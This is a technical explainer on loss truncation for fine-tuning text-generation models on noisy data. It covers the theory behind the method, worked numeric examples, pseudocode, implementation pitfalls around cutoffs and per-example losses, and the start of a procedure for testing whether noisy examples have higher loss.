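# Loss truncation for noisy fine-tuning data: how it works and when a single loss cutoff fails

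## What loss truncation does and which data problem it addresses

Loss truncation is a way to train a text-generating model on data that contains bad examples. It skips the examples to which the model gives the lowest probability, on the assumption that these are mostly the bad ones. Kang and Hashimoto (2020) introduced the method in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* for generating news headlines, a task in which trained models often add facts that are not in the article. Most later work with it concerns summarization and text simplification.

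### Fine-tuning and the loss on a target

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large amount of general text and then fine-tune it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines fine-tuning as taking a fully pretrained model and running further training passes on new data. For summarization, each training example pairs an input, such as an article, with a target, the summary that the model should learn to produce. When the data come as such pairs, Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a current open-source fine-tuning tool, by default computes the loss on the target alone, so the input serves only as context.

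A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In an illustration by Jurafsky and Martin, after the words "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The loss at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that comes next in the target. This is called the negative log-likelihood (NLL), or log loss. If the next word is "all", the loss is 0.82. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.001 gives 6.9.

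There are two ways to combine a target's token losses into one loss for the whole example. The probabilities below are made up for a five-word summary.

| Token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| trial | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| included | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 34 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| women | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The sum is 3.10 and the mean is 0.62. If the summary continues with three more words, "with twin pregnancies", at probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the sum rises to 4.00 while the mean falls to 0.50. Both summaries may be correct, so the choice between sum and mean matters for any method that ranks examples by loss. Ranking by the sum pushes long targets towards the top, even when every word in them is right. Ranking by the mean removes most of that effect, but it spreads the loss from a single wrong word over the whole text. In a summary of 200 tokens with a mean loss of 0.62,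 one false number at a probability of 0.001 raises the mean only to about 0.65.

### Why log loss teaches the bad targets too

Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over the data, and the loss does not depend on whether a target is true. Suppose half of a set of medical summaries contain a sentence giving the date of the literature search, and the inputs hold no clue as to which half. If a model gives this sentence a probability of 0.01, its loss is 4.6 when the sentence appears and almost zero when it does not, an average of about 2.3. If the model gives it a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69 in both cases. Training therefore moves the probability towards 0.5, the sentence's frequency in the data. A model that samples from its own probabilities will then include the sentence in about half of its summaries, and the date will be a guess.

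Improbable targets also carry extra weight because the loss has no upper limit. A token with a probability of 0.001 adds about as much loss as ten tokens at 0.5, and a token at one in a million has a loss of 13.8. Kang and Hashimoto point out that a single target with a probability of zero makes the loss on the entire dataset infinite. If a batch holds nine examples with a loss of 3 and one with a loss of 40, that one example accounts for about 60 percent of the total loss.

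In a toy problem, Kang and Hashimoto fit a single bell curve to a clump of valid points at zero and a smaller clump of invalid points to the right. The curve with the lowest log loss covers both clumps and peaks at about 3, where there is hardly any data. Taking only the model's most likely output doesn't help, because that output almost never appears in the data. Choosing outputs more carefully after training therefore can't always fix the problem. Kang and Hashimoto conclude that either the model must represent the invalid data explicitly or the loss must be able to ignore them.

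### Noisy, clean and hard examples

A noisy example is a training pair whose target is wrong for its input. The dataset in *Paragraph-level Simplification of Medical Texts* (2021) pairs 4,459 technical abstracts of medical reviews with plain-language summaries by the reviews' authors. In *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, Flores and Cohan (2024) print one pair whose summary reads "The evidence is current to September 2015", a date that the abstract does not give. Such sentences probably recur because Cochrane, which publishes the reviews, offers its authors a template that asks for the month and year of the search and suggests a stock sentence for it.

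The sentence is presumably true, but it is still noise, because a model can't work out the date from the abstract alone and learns from the pair to make one up. Flores and Cohan compared several models' summaries of a review that had found a single trial with 34 women. One model dated the evidence to February 2019, another to September 2016, and a third to both May 2017 and March 2017 in the same summary.

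A clean example is a pair whose target is valid for its input. One news article in Kang and Hashimoto's data reports a health minister's statement that at least two people in eastern Turkey have tested positive for bird flu, and its headline is "Two test positive for bird flu virus in Turkey". A reader can verify every word of the headline from the article.

A hard example is a clean one on which the model still has high loss. The same data contain an article about floods in southern Africa, a region it describes as already suffering severe food shortages, under a headline that calls the region "famine-hit". The headline compresses the article accurately enough to count as clean, but a model would probably give "famine-hit" little probability and favour a word closer to the article's own. A strict reader could call the headline noisy because food shortages fall short of famine, so the line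 between hard and noisy examples is sometimes a judgement. Whether an example is noisy depends only on the pair, but whether it is hard also depends on the model, since a better one may have low loss on the same headline.

Noise of this kind is common and often arises without anyone making a mistake. Flores and Cohan note that a news dataset may use an article's body as the input and its headline as the target, so a name that appears only in the headline becomes an unsupported fact. When Kang and Hashimoto sorted 300 headlines from the Gigaword news dataset by hand, 35 percent required facts that were absent from the input. Flores and Cohan ran an automatic check for unsupported names, dates and numbers on 100 targets from each of five datasets. It flagged 14 in ASSET, a set of sentences simplified by annotators, 68 in the medical summaries and 83 in XSum, a set of one-line BBC summaries.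 The check is strict because it counts correct background knowledge as noise, but that alone cannot explain such large differences between datasets.

Wrong targets in the training data can greatly reduce a model's accuracy, but the effect depends on the model and task. The experiments in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) corrupted 20, 30 or 40 percent of the training examples for three tasks: judging whether a review is positive, answering questions about a passage and translating English into French. Some runs replaced the target with a wrong one, while others put typing or grammar errors into the input and left the target alone. With 40 percent wrong targets, the accuracy of Qwen2-0.5B on reviews fell from 94.4 to 57.7 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing. With typing errors in 40 percent of the inputs, it stayed at 94.2 percent. The larger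 Llama-2-7B fell from 94.1 to 85.1 percent on reviews with 40 percent wrong targets, while its translation score fell only slightly, from 52.0 to 50.4.

These results support looking for harmful noise in the targets, though the exact sizes of the drops in score are less reliable. Llama-2 scored 52.2 on question answering with 30 percent wrong targets and 73.9 with 40 percent, which makes little sense unless results vary a good deal between runs. The wrong answers and translations were also random replacements, a much cruder fault than an unsupported date. The three models are old or small by the standards of late 2026, so the study doesn't directly measure the damage to today's strongest systems. Size alone may not protect those systems, since *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination* (2025), a test of 23 small models, found that the larger and more capable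 ones were more susceptible to data with corrupted meaning.

### The cutoff, the assumption and the objection

Loss truncation uses each example's loss, which training computes anyway, to decide which examples to remove as noisy. This avoids having people check the examples or training a second model to detect noise.

It needs a cutoff, and it usually gets one from a quantile, a value that splits a sorted list at a chosen share. Suppose ten examples have losses of 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8, 14 and 21. The 0.8 quantile lies between 8 and 14, because eight of the ten losses are below that point. The user chooses the drop fraction, written c, and the cutoff is the 1 − c quantile of recent losses. With c = 0.2, the examples with losses of 14 and 21 are above the cutoff. The training program sets their loss to zero, so they have no effect on the weights at that step:

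truncated loss = NLL if NLL < cutoff, otherwise 0

Loss truncation compares each example's current loss with the cutoff, so an example discarded at one point can be used again later if its loss has fallen. Because the cutoff is a quantile of the losses, setting c = 0.2 discards roughly a fifth of the examples even if none of them are noisy.

Loss truncation trains on all the data for a while (the hot start), then ignores every example whose loss is above a running quantile. Kang and Hashimoto prove that log loss on the remaining data, plus a term that grows with the fraction removed, c, limits how far the model's output can differ from human text. The proof does not specify which examples to remove.

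Loss truncation removes the highest-loss examples on the assumption that noisy examples have higher loss than clean ones. Kang and Hashimoto observed this in their headlines, plausibly because a fact missing from the article is difficult to predict from it. They also acknowledge that truncation biases the model towards titles that are easy to predict. The method benefits from this bias when the easy titles are also the accurate ones, but a low cutoff would remove hard examples such as the "famine-hit" headline along with the invented dates.

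The main objection to loss truncation is that the losses of noisy and clean examples may overlap, in which case any single cutoff either keeps some noise or discards good data. Flores and Cohan found this overlap in summarization and simplification data, where noisy targets had only slightly higher loss after one epoch of training. The amount of overlap also seems to depend on the model. In *MANTRA*, Zhao, Fard and Wu (2025) added noise to training data for code models, and the losses of noisy and clean examples differed clearly in CodeLlama but much less in StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5-Coder. In one of their two tasks, they replaced summaries with random tokens, which should be about the easiest kind of noise to detect.

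## What the theory guarantees and what it leaves to the loss ranking

Kang and Hashimoto want a model whose text readers cannot tell from human text. They measure how close a model comes to this with total variation distance, which their proof bounds.

### Total variation distance

Kang and Hashimoto set the total variation distance between the model and the reference equal to one minus twice the error rate of the best possible judge. The reference is the process that produced the human-written targets. The judge sees an article and a headline that is equally likely to come from either source, and guesses which source wrote it. The judge knows how often each source writes each headline and picks the more likely source. If the two sources are identical, the judge is wrong half the time and the distance is 0. If they never write the same headline, the judge is never wrong and the distance is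 1.

Suppose editors give an article headline A 50 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 20 percent, while a model writes A 60 percent of the time, B 40 percent and never C. The judge does best by answering "human" for C and "model" for A and B. This is correct for every model headline and a fifth of the human ones, or 60 percent overall, so the error rate is 0.4 and the distance is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. A quicker method, also used in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (Ji, Ke and colleagues, 2023), is to add the smaller of the two probabilities for each headline (0.5 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.8) and subtract the sum from one.

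This distance suits noisy data because leaving out a target increases the distance by at most the target's share. If C is a headline with an invented fact, a model that never writes it increases the distance by at most 0.2.

Training on the distance directly is difficult because, as Ji and colleagues point out, calculating it requires the probability of each target under the reference distribution, and a dataset contains only samples. A second network can be trained as the judge instead, but Kang and Hashimoto found that this worked poorly for text. They therefore looked for an upper bound on the distance that is easy to minimise.

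### Pinsker's inequality

Ordinary training already minimises such a quantity. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference to the model is the model's average log loss minus the loss that a perfect copy of the reference would have. No training step can change the reference, so lowering the log loss lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. Pinsker's inequality connects it to the judge:

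distance² ≤ ½ × KL(reference ‖ model)

When the KL divergence is small, a low log loss therefore guarantees text that is hard to tell from human text, but this guarantee is lost when the model gives some targets very little probability. Suppose the model in the headline example writes C 1 percent of the time, A 59 percent and B 40 percent. The distance is 0.19, the KL divergence is 0.43 and Pinsker's limit on the distance is 0.46. If the probability of C falls to one in a million and A and B return to about 60 and 40 percent, the distance rises only to 0.20. The KL divergence rises to 2.26 and the limit to 1.06, which is useless because no distance can exceed 1. If the probability of C is exactly zero, the KL divergence is infinite.

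A better inequality does not solve this. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, notes that Pinsker's inequality is useless whenever the KL divergence is above 2, and recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber bound, √(1 − e^(−KL)), which never exceeds 1. For the one-in-a-million case it gives 0.95, still far above 0.20. The problem is the KL divergence itself, which a few targets can raise without limit while barely affecting the judge.

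### The bound after removing data

Kang and Hashimoto's solution is to measure the KL divergence on only part of the data. Split the reference into a kept share 1 − c and a removed share c, in any way at all:

reference = (1 − c) × kept + c × removed

Their Proposition 1 then states that

distance(model, reference)² ≤ ½ × KL(kept ‖ model) + 2c + c²

The proof takes three steps.

1. Removing the share c moves the reference by at most c. Rearranging the split gives kept − reference = c × (kept − removed), and the distance between the kept and removed parts is at most 1.
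2. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the model to the reference is at most d + c, where d is the distance from the model to the kept data.
3. Squaring gives d² + 2cd + c². Pinsker's inequality limits d² to half the KL divergence from the kept data to the model, and 2cd is at most 2c because d is at most 1.

If a model reproduces a share 1 − c of the data perfectly and gives the remaining targets zero probability, its KL divergence to the full data is infinite. Its true distance is just c, because the judge can spot only the targets that the model never writes. If truncation removes those targets, the KL divergence to the kept data is zero and the proposition guarantees a distance of at most √(2c + c²).

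| Share removed, c | True distance | Limit from Proposition 1 | Perfect judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 52.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 55% |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 60% |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 70% |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.25 | 80% |

The limit is now finite instead of infinite only because truncation removes every target that the model can't produce. If 20 percent of targets are like this and c = 0.1, half of them stay in the kept data and the KL divergence is still infinite.

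Squaring causes much of the gap between the true distance and the limit. Stopping the derivation after the triangle inequality gives distance ≤ √(½ KL) + c, and the right-hand side equals the true distance in every row of the table.

### One bell curve, two clumps

Kang and Hashimoto's toy problem, with rounder numbers, shows the effect on a fitted model. In the data, 80 percent of the points form a bell curve around 0 and 20 percent form one around 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. The model is a single bell curve of the same width, and training can only move its centre.

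The log loss of such a curve grows with the squared distance between each point and the centre, so the best centre is the average of all points, 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2, where almost no data lie. Loss truncation then drops the 20 percent of points with the highest loss. Points near 10 are eight units from the centre, with a loss of about 33, while points near 0 are two units away, with a loss of about 3. All the dropped points therefore come from the clump near 10, and refitting to the rest moves the centre to 0.

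| | Centre at 2 | Centre at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss on all data | 9.4 | 11.4 |
| KL divergence to all data | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| KL divergence to kept data | 2 | 0 |
| Limit from Proposition 1 (c = 0.2) | 1.20 | 0.66 |
| True distance | 0.72 | 0.20 |

On the full data, the curve that a perfect judge would recognise 86 percent of the time has a lower log loss than the one the judge would recognise 60 percent of the time. The truncated bound ranks the two correctly. Kang and Hashimoto plot the same comparison for their own clumps, also with c = 0.2, and the centre that minimises their bound is close to the one that minimises the true distance.

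### Which examples to remove

In the toy problem, the noisy points near 10 also have the highest loss. Proposition 1 does not require this, because its inequality holds whichever share of the data is removed, even if that share is chosen at random.

Adding a third clump can break the match. Let 60 percent of the points be valid and near 0, 20 percent valid but unusual and near 10, and 20 percent noisy and near 1. The average is 2.2, so the noisy points have the lowest loss and the unusual valid points the highest. Truncation with c = 0.2 removes the valid points near 10, which raises the noise rate from 20 to 25 percent. The bound also favours this mistake, because a single curve then fits the kept data with a KL divergence under 0.1. Removing the noisy points instead leaves two distant clumps, and the best curve has a KL divergence of about 8.8.

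This happens because the proposition measures distance to the reference, which includes the noise. Suppose 20 percent of the targets are noisy and have no overlap with the clean ones. A model that has perfectly learned only the clean targets is then at a distance of 0.2, while one that has also learned the noise is at 0. Log loss can make the penalty for omitting the noise infinite, and total variation distance caps it at 0.2, but under both measures the clean model still scores worse than the one that learned the noise.

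Whether loss truncation works as a noise filter depends on which examples it drops. Kang and Hashimoto say that dropping the highest-loss examples is a heuristic. Ideally one would try every possible selection, but there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to drop 20 examples out of 100. Ranking by loss takes almost no compute, and in their headlines, high-loss examples tended to contain invented facts.

Statisticians have long used the same shortcut, called trimming. A trimmed mean, for instance, leaves out the most extreme values before averaging. *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* (2022) extends the idea to fitted models by looking for the parameters and the subset of the data that together give the lowest total loss. Solving for both at once is hard, so the method alternates between them. *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed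 Loss Minimization* (2018) similarly keeps the examples with the smallest current loss, updates the model on them and repeats. Loss truncation is close to a running version of this procedure that uses a quantile of recent losses instead of a full sort. Kang and Hashimoto relate their work to a model of contamination in which someone, possibly an adversary, has altered a small share of the data. They chose truncation because few of the more elaborate robust methods can handle datasets of millions of examples.

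For a fixed model, dropping the highest-loss examples gives the lowest possible log loss on the rest, but not always the lowest KL divergence, which the proposition uses. The KL divergence to the kept data is the log loss on those data minus their entropy, which is the loss of a model that matches their distribution exactly. The entropy depends on which examples are kept, but Kang and Hashimoto leave it out when ranking them.

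Dropping the highest-loss examples does harm when the data are clean. Suppose there is no noise and the model already matches the reference exactly. Dropping a random 20 percent of the data leaves its distribution unchanged. Dropping the 20 percent with the highest loss removes the targets that are rare for their inputs, and the KL divergence to the kept data rises from 0 to 0.22. If training continues until the model matches the kept data, the model ends up at a distance of 0.2 from the human text it used to match.

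### How much the guarantee is worth

Even with the right examples removed, the bound is rarely small enough to certify a model. The constant 2c + c² passes 1 when c exceeds √2 − 1, about 0.41, and beyond that the proposition gives no information even for a model that fits the kept data perfectly. Kang and Hashimoto used c = 0.6 for their headlines, which makes the constant 1.56. At that setting, the unsquared version of the bound is below 1 only if the KL divergence to the kept data is under 0.32. KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a text, so for a 20-token headline the model's average loss per token would have to be within 0.016 of the ideal.

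No one can check that directly, because the loss of a perfect copy of human writers is unknown. A developer can compute the log loss, which is at least as large as the KL divergence. The headlines that Kang and Hashimoto judged to be fully supported by their articles had an average loss of 20.5 under a standard model, and half of that is more than ten times the largest possible squared distance. The proposition gives good reason to expect that a log loss that ignores some data can beat one that doesn't, but only experiments can show whether it does at c = 0.6.

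In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) describe the trade-off without relying on the constant. They use precision, the share of a model's outputs that are plausible under the reference, and recall, the share of the reference that the model covers. They prove that minimising the truncated loss amounts to maximising precision with recall held at 1 − c, the share of data kept. As the loss approaches its minimum, precision approaches 1 and recall approaches 1 − c. "Plausible" again means plausible under the training data, so a made-up date counts as precise if such dates are common in the remaining targets.

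Their experiment agrees with the precision half of this result. They fine-tuned Olmo-1B, a small open model, to write stories from prompts, and dropping a quarter of the data raised precision from 81.4 to 85.5 percent. Recall was 8.9 percent with and without truncation, which was probably too low for a loss of coverage to show. But MAUVE, a score for how closely generated text resembles human text, fell from 0.104 to 0.074.

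Ji and colleagues saw a more visible loss of coverage on the same story data. Their truncated model's outputs had a length of 384, compared with 511 after ordinary training. They attribute the difference to the loss ranking, which put many long stories above the cutoff.

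## Running loss truncation step by step

Loss truncation adds only a few lines to an ordinary fine-tuning script. The added code stores recent losses, takes a quantile of them, and multiplies the loss of any example above that quantile by zero.

### The training loop

The pseudocode below follows the procedure of Kang and Hashimoto, with W for the number of stored losses and R for the number of examples between two updates of the cutoff:

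```
recent = the last W example losses (empty at first)
cutoff = infinity

for step = 1 to total steps:
    compute loss[i] for each example i in the batch
    add these losses to recent, removing the oldest
    every R examples: cutoff = (1 - c) quantile of recent

    if step <= hot-start steps:
        mask[i] = 1 for every i
    else:
        mask[i] = 1 if loss[i] < cutoff, otherwise 0

    batch loss = sum of mask[i] * loss[i], divided by batch size
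    update the weights with the gradient of the batch loss
```

Kang and Hashimoto set both W and R to 10,000. The cutoff starts at infinity, so the program drops nothing until it first estimates the cutoff. It stores losses during the hot start, so a cutoff is ready when truncation begins.

The stored losses must include those of the dropped examples. If a program stores only the losses of the examples it kept, each new cutoff is a quantile of an already truncated list. With c = 0.2 and otherwise unchanged losses, the first cutoff keeps 80 percent of the examples, the second 64 percent and the third 51 percent.

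Truncation does not save computation, because the model has to process an example before its loss can be compared with the cutoff. Kang and Hashimoto trained both the truncated and ordinary models for 200,000 steps. At c = 0.6, only about 40 percent of the examples in the truncated half of training affected the weights.

### A batch of eight examples

Suppose c = 0.25 and the 0.75 quantile of the last 10,000 losses is 33. The made-up batch below lists each example's loss and its gradient for a single weight. Training moves a weight in the direction opposite to its gradient.

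| Example | Loss | Mask | Gradient | Gradient after mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 16 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 19 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 21 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 25 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 29 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 37 | 0 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 8 | 46 | 0 | −2.8 | 0 |

Ordinary training averages all eight gradients and gets −0.30, so it raises the weight. Two examples cause this by outweighing the other six. With those two masked, the remaining gradients add up to 1.8, or an average of 0.225 over the batch of eight, so training lowers the weight.

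Truncation happens to drop exactly a quarter of this batch. The program calculates the cutoff from thousands of earlier examples, so it may drop nothing from one batch and half of the next.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) instead takes the quantile within each batch when training robot control, after the researchers noticed that 5 to 10 percent of samples had unusually high losses. The cutoff is the larger of this quantile and a fixed minimum, so a batch in which every loss is low keeps all its samples. The paper warns that a large loss does not by itself show that the recorded human action was wrong.

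A quantile computed within the batch is always current, but it is unreliable when batches are small. It cannot work with a batch size of one, which Flores and Cohan used for their medical summaries.

### Averaging over the batch or over the kept examples

In the README of their published code, Kang and Hashimoto multiply the losses by the mask and average over the full batch, including the zeros, which gives the 0.225 above. Dividing by the six kept examples would give 0.30. *SignRoundV2* (2025), a method for storing a model's weights in fewer bits, instead excludes the largest 0.1 percent of losses and divides by the number that remain.

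With plain stochastic gradient descent, each step is proportional to the gradient, so averaging over the full batch shrinks the step by roughly the share of examples dropped. At c = 0.6, the step is about 0.4 times as large as it would be if the average covered only the kept examples. Kang and Hashimoto trained this way, and they also started the truncated phase at a learning rate of 0.1, while the ordinary run started at 1. A low learning rate late in training can improve a model on its own, so a fair comparison should give the untruncated model the same schedule.

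The Adam optimiser, now far more common for fine-tuning, rescales each gradient by its recent size, which cancels most of a constant shrinkage. Averaging over the full batch then has the advantage of giving every kept example the same weight in the gradient. Dividing by the number kept would give a single kept example in a batch of eight as much influence as all eight examples together in an untruncated batch, and it would divide by zero when truncation drops the whole batch.

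With a batch size of one, loss truncation routinely drops the whole batch. The gradient is then zero, but Adam still moves the weights a little because it also uses an average of earlier gradients. A script can avoid this by skipping the update whenever the mask contains only zeros.

The mean loss of the batch above is 25.6 without the mask and 15.3 with it, so the logged training loss would fall sharply when truncation starts, even if the model had not improved. Logging the unmasked loss as well avoids mistaking this drop for improvement.

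### Why training starts on all the data

One reason Kang and Hashimoto give for the hot start is that loss is a poor indicator of an example's quality at the beginning of training, so an early cutoff would remove valid examples. They found that after a hot start, truncation mostly removed invalid headlines. Starting from a pretrained model does not remove the problem. In each of Flores and Cohan's five datasets, noisy and clean examples did not differ significantly in loss before fine-tuning.

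The second reason for the hot start is that the model can still learn from a bad example. A headline with an invented date is usually grammatical and has the right length and style, and the hot start lets the model learn from it before truncation removes it. This mattered for Kang and Hashimoto, who trained a small recurrent network. It probably matters less for a current language model, which writes fluent text before any fine-tuning but may still need to learn the task's format.

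A hot start can also be too long. As Ji and colleagues put it, the model that ranks the examples should be neither too random nor too certain, and it is hard to tell when to stop. Once a model has learned how often the medical summaries include the stock sentence about the date of the evidence, that sentence adds little loss apart from the month and year, which are still hard to predict. In *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021) found that models trained on the BBC summaries learned unsupported details later than supported ones, which favours a short hot start.

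Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Error Norm Truncation* that the result of loss truncation depends too much on when truncation begins. A model trained from scratch learns and forgets individual examples several times, so an example can rank as clean at one step and noisy at another. When they trained GPT-2 Large on Wikipedia text with starting points from 0 to 1,000 updates, the results of their own method varied less than those of loss truncation. The objection is weaker for fine-tuning, where Li and colleagues themselves rely on the pretrained model to judge the data.

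Published runs split training between the two phases very differently:

| Run | Ordinary training | Truncated training | Drop fraction c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and Hashimoto, headlines | 100,000 steps | 100,000 steps | 0.6 |
| Ji and colleagues, headlines | 1 epoch | 4 epochs | 0.2 |
| Ji and colleagues, stories | 1 epoch | 4 epochs | 0.1 |
| Ji and colleagues, translation | 10 epochs | 70 epochs | 0.1 |

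Ji and colleagues chose each c by its score on held-out data, trying values between 0.1 and 0.3 for headlines and stories and between 0.05 and 0.4 for translation. They did not tune the length of the hot start in the same way, so the best length is still unknown.

### A cutoff that lags behind the model

With Kang and Hashimoto's settings, the program computes the cutoff from the losses of the last 10,000 examples and uses it for the next 10,000. By the end of that interval, the oldest of those losses are 20,000 examples old. This does no harm when the losses are stable, but the cutoff can be too high if they fall. Suppose c = 0.2 and the losses are spread evenly between 0 and 10 while the program collects them, so the cutoff is 8. If the model then improves until the losses are spread between 0 and 8, truncation drops nothing until the next update.

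Losses fall fastest at the beginning of fine-tuning. On the medical summaries, Flores and Cohan found that the average loss fell from 8.4 to 0.65 for noisy examples and from 9.1 to 0.44 for clean ones after one epoch. A cutoff based on the first few hundred examples would be far too high for most of that epoch.

Updating more often reduces the lag, and Flores and Cohan recomputed the cutoff every 1,000 examples. A shorter list of losses gives a slightly less precise quantile. If the examples come in random order and the losses are stable, a cutoff computed from 10,000 losses with c = 0.2 will nearly always drop between 19 and 21 percent of later examples. With 1,000 losses the range is about 17 to 23 percent, and with 64 it is about 10 to 30 percent.

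### The delay on small datasets

Loss truncation is ordinary training until the program computes its first cutoff, which can take much of the run on a small dataset. The table covers two update intervals on each of the five datasets that Flores and Cohan used, for a single epoch. Two of these datasets have not come up before. MedEasi pairs sentences, mostly on medical topics, with simpler versions, and CNN/DailyMail pairs news articles with their highlights.

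| Dataset | Training examples | Epoch gone by first cutoff, every 10,000 | Epoch gone by first cutoff, every 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedEasi | 1,397 | all | 72% |
| Medical summaries | 3,568 | all | 28% |
| ASSET | 20,000 | 50% | 5% |
| XSum | 204,045 | 5% | 0.5% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 287,113 | 3% | 0.3% |

With an interval of 10,000, one epoch on either of the two smallest datasets would involve no truncation. With an interval of 1,000, a cutoff applies only to the last 397 MedEasi examples, so a drop fraction of 0.2 removes about 79 examples, or 6 percent of the dataset.

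For datasets with fewer than 10,000 examples, Kang and Hashimoto suggest estimating the quantile over the whole dataset. This requires either a full epoch of ordinary training or an extra pass that computes losses without changing the weights. The extra pass takes little compute on a few thousand examples, but it should come after the hot start, since an untrained model's losses are a poor guide to which examples are noisy.

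Training on several graphics processors can lengthen the delay. If each of eight processors keeps its own list of 10,000 losses, filling the lists takes 80,000 examples. Pooling the losses avoids this and gives all the processors the same cutoff.

### One loss per example

The program needs one loss value per example, and how it computes that value affects which examples it drops. In the README, Kang and Hashimoto use PyTorch to compute a separate loss for each token, then average these losses over all positions in each sequence.

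This average can include padding, the filler tokens that programs add to shorter texts in a batch to match the length of the longest. Scripts usually set the loss on padding to zero, but an average over all positions still counts those positions. A ten-token headline with a total loss of 30 scores 3.0 when it is the longest text in its batch, and 1.5 when the longest has 20 tokens. Whether truncation drops the headline can therefore depend on the other examples in its batch. Within one batch, the program divides every total by the same length, so the scores rank examples by total loss. Across batches, the lengths can differ, so the scores may not rank examples by either total loss or mean loss per real token.

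The same recipe can cause a larger error with current language models, which usually process the article and the summary as one sequence. Fine-tuning scripts exclude the article from the loss by giving its tokens a special label, often −100, as *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (2026) describes. These positions have zero loss but remain in the array, so they lower the average. A 50-token summary with a loss of 1.0 per token scores 0.05 after a 950-token article and 0.10 after a 450-token one. Truncation would therefore tend to drop the summaries of short articles, whatever their quality. Dividing the summed loss by the number of target tokens that count towards it fixes this.

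The README's code also assumes that the array lists the first token of every example, then the second token of every example, and so on. Many current scripts instead list all the tokens of one example before starting the next. With two examples a and b of three tokens each, the order is then a1, a2, a3, b1, b2, b3, and the code would average a1, a3 and b2 into one score and a2, b1 and b3 into the other. It would run without an error message, but the ranking would be meaningless. Kang and Hashimoto warn in the README that other loss functions may need to be aggregated differently.

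After handling padding, a developer must still choose between the sum and the mean of the token losses, and published work is inconsistent. Kang and Hashimoto report average losses of 20.5 for supported headlines and 34.3 for unsupported ones. These must be sums, since a mean loss of 20.5 would imply a probability of about one in 800 million for a typical token. The README uses a mean. Flores and Cohan define the loss as a sum, but their averages after one epoch lie between 0.03 and 0.65. These are almost certainly means, since a sum of 0.65 over a 200-token summary would require an average probability above 0.99 per token.

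Ranking examples by summed or mean token loss makes little difference for headlines of similar length. When lengths vary, the mean over non-padding target tokens is the safer default, because ranking by the sum tends to drop long targets. A script can also use the mean to decide which examples to drop, then train on the rest with its usual loss.

### What the reported drop fractions mean

Kang and Hashimoto set c to 0.6, which by their definition means that truncation removes 60 percent of the headlines. Only about 35 percent were noisy, so truncation would have removed about 38 percent of the clean headlines even with a perfect ranking.

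One of the paper's experiments raises some doubt about whether c is the share of data dropped. The researchers varied c while training a model to write restaurant descriptions and scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written text. Ordinary training scored 0.64, while truncation scored 0.69 at c = 0.5 and 0.72 at c = 0.9. If c is the share dropped, the best model spent its truncated phase on the easiest tenth of the data. That is possible, because easy targets tend to use common wording, which BLEU rewards. The result would be less surprising if c in this experiment were the share kept, so that the best model dropped only 10 percent.

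If the same were true of the headline model, it would have dropped 40 percent of its data, and the constant in Proposition 1 would be 0.96 instead of 1.56. The README calls the parameter `dropc`, which suggests a share to drop, but does not list the values used for the published results. Because the paper's definition is explicit, dropping 60 percent remains the better reading, though some doubt remains for anyone copying the setting.

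Flores and Cohan's training details list an "80% truncate rate" for all five datasets, which is ambiguous. Taken literally, this means dropping 80 percent of the examples, but their introduction describes the method as ignoring losses above, for example, the 80th quantile, which would drop 20 percent. The second reading seems more likely, because removing 80 percent of a dataset as clean as ASSET would be an odd choice. However, they adapted their program from Kang and Hashimoto's, where setting `dropc` to 0.8 would presumably drop 80 percent.

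Ji and colleagues describe c as the fraction of samples that truncation drops, so their values of 0.1 and 0.2 mean dropping 10 and 20 percent. Li and colleagues define c the same way and tried 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 with the published code. However, they also write that the cutoff is the c-th percentile of the losses. Taken literally, that would remove 90 percent of the data at c = 0.1. This looks like a slip, since their formula compares probabilities, and the least probable tenth of the examples is the tenth with the highest loss.

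A developer can avoid this confusion by logging the share of zeros in the mask. Once the cutoff has settled, a run meant to drop 20 percent should show about 0.2. A value near 0.8 means the program is using the setting as the share to keep.

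## Testing whether noisy examples have higher loss

Loss truncation can filter noise only if noisy examples tend to have higher loss than clean ones. A developer can check this before dropping any data by hand-labelling a few hundred examples and running the model over them once. In published measurements on six datasets, the gap in loss was large in one and mostly small in the other five, where the losses of noisy and clean examples overlapped heavily.

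### The steps

1. Draw about 300 examples at random from the training data and keep them out of the hot start.
2. Read each input and target and label the pair noisy or clean, without looking at any losses.
3. Run the hot start on the remaining data with the model and settings planned for the real run.
4. Compute each labelled example's loss at the point where truncation would begin, with the same formula as the training script.
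5. Plot a histogram of the noisy examples' losses and one of the clean examples' losses on the same axis, each scaled to a total area of one.
6. Compute the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the loss ranks noisy examples above clean ones.

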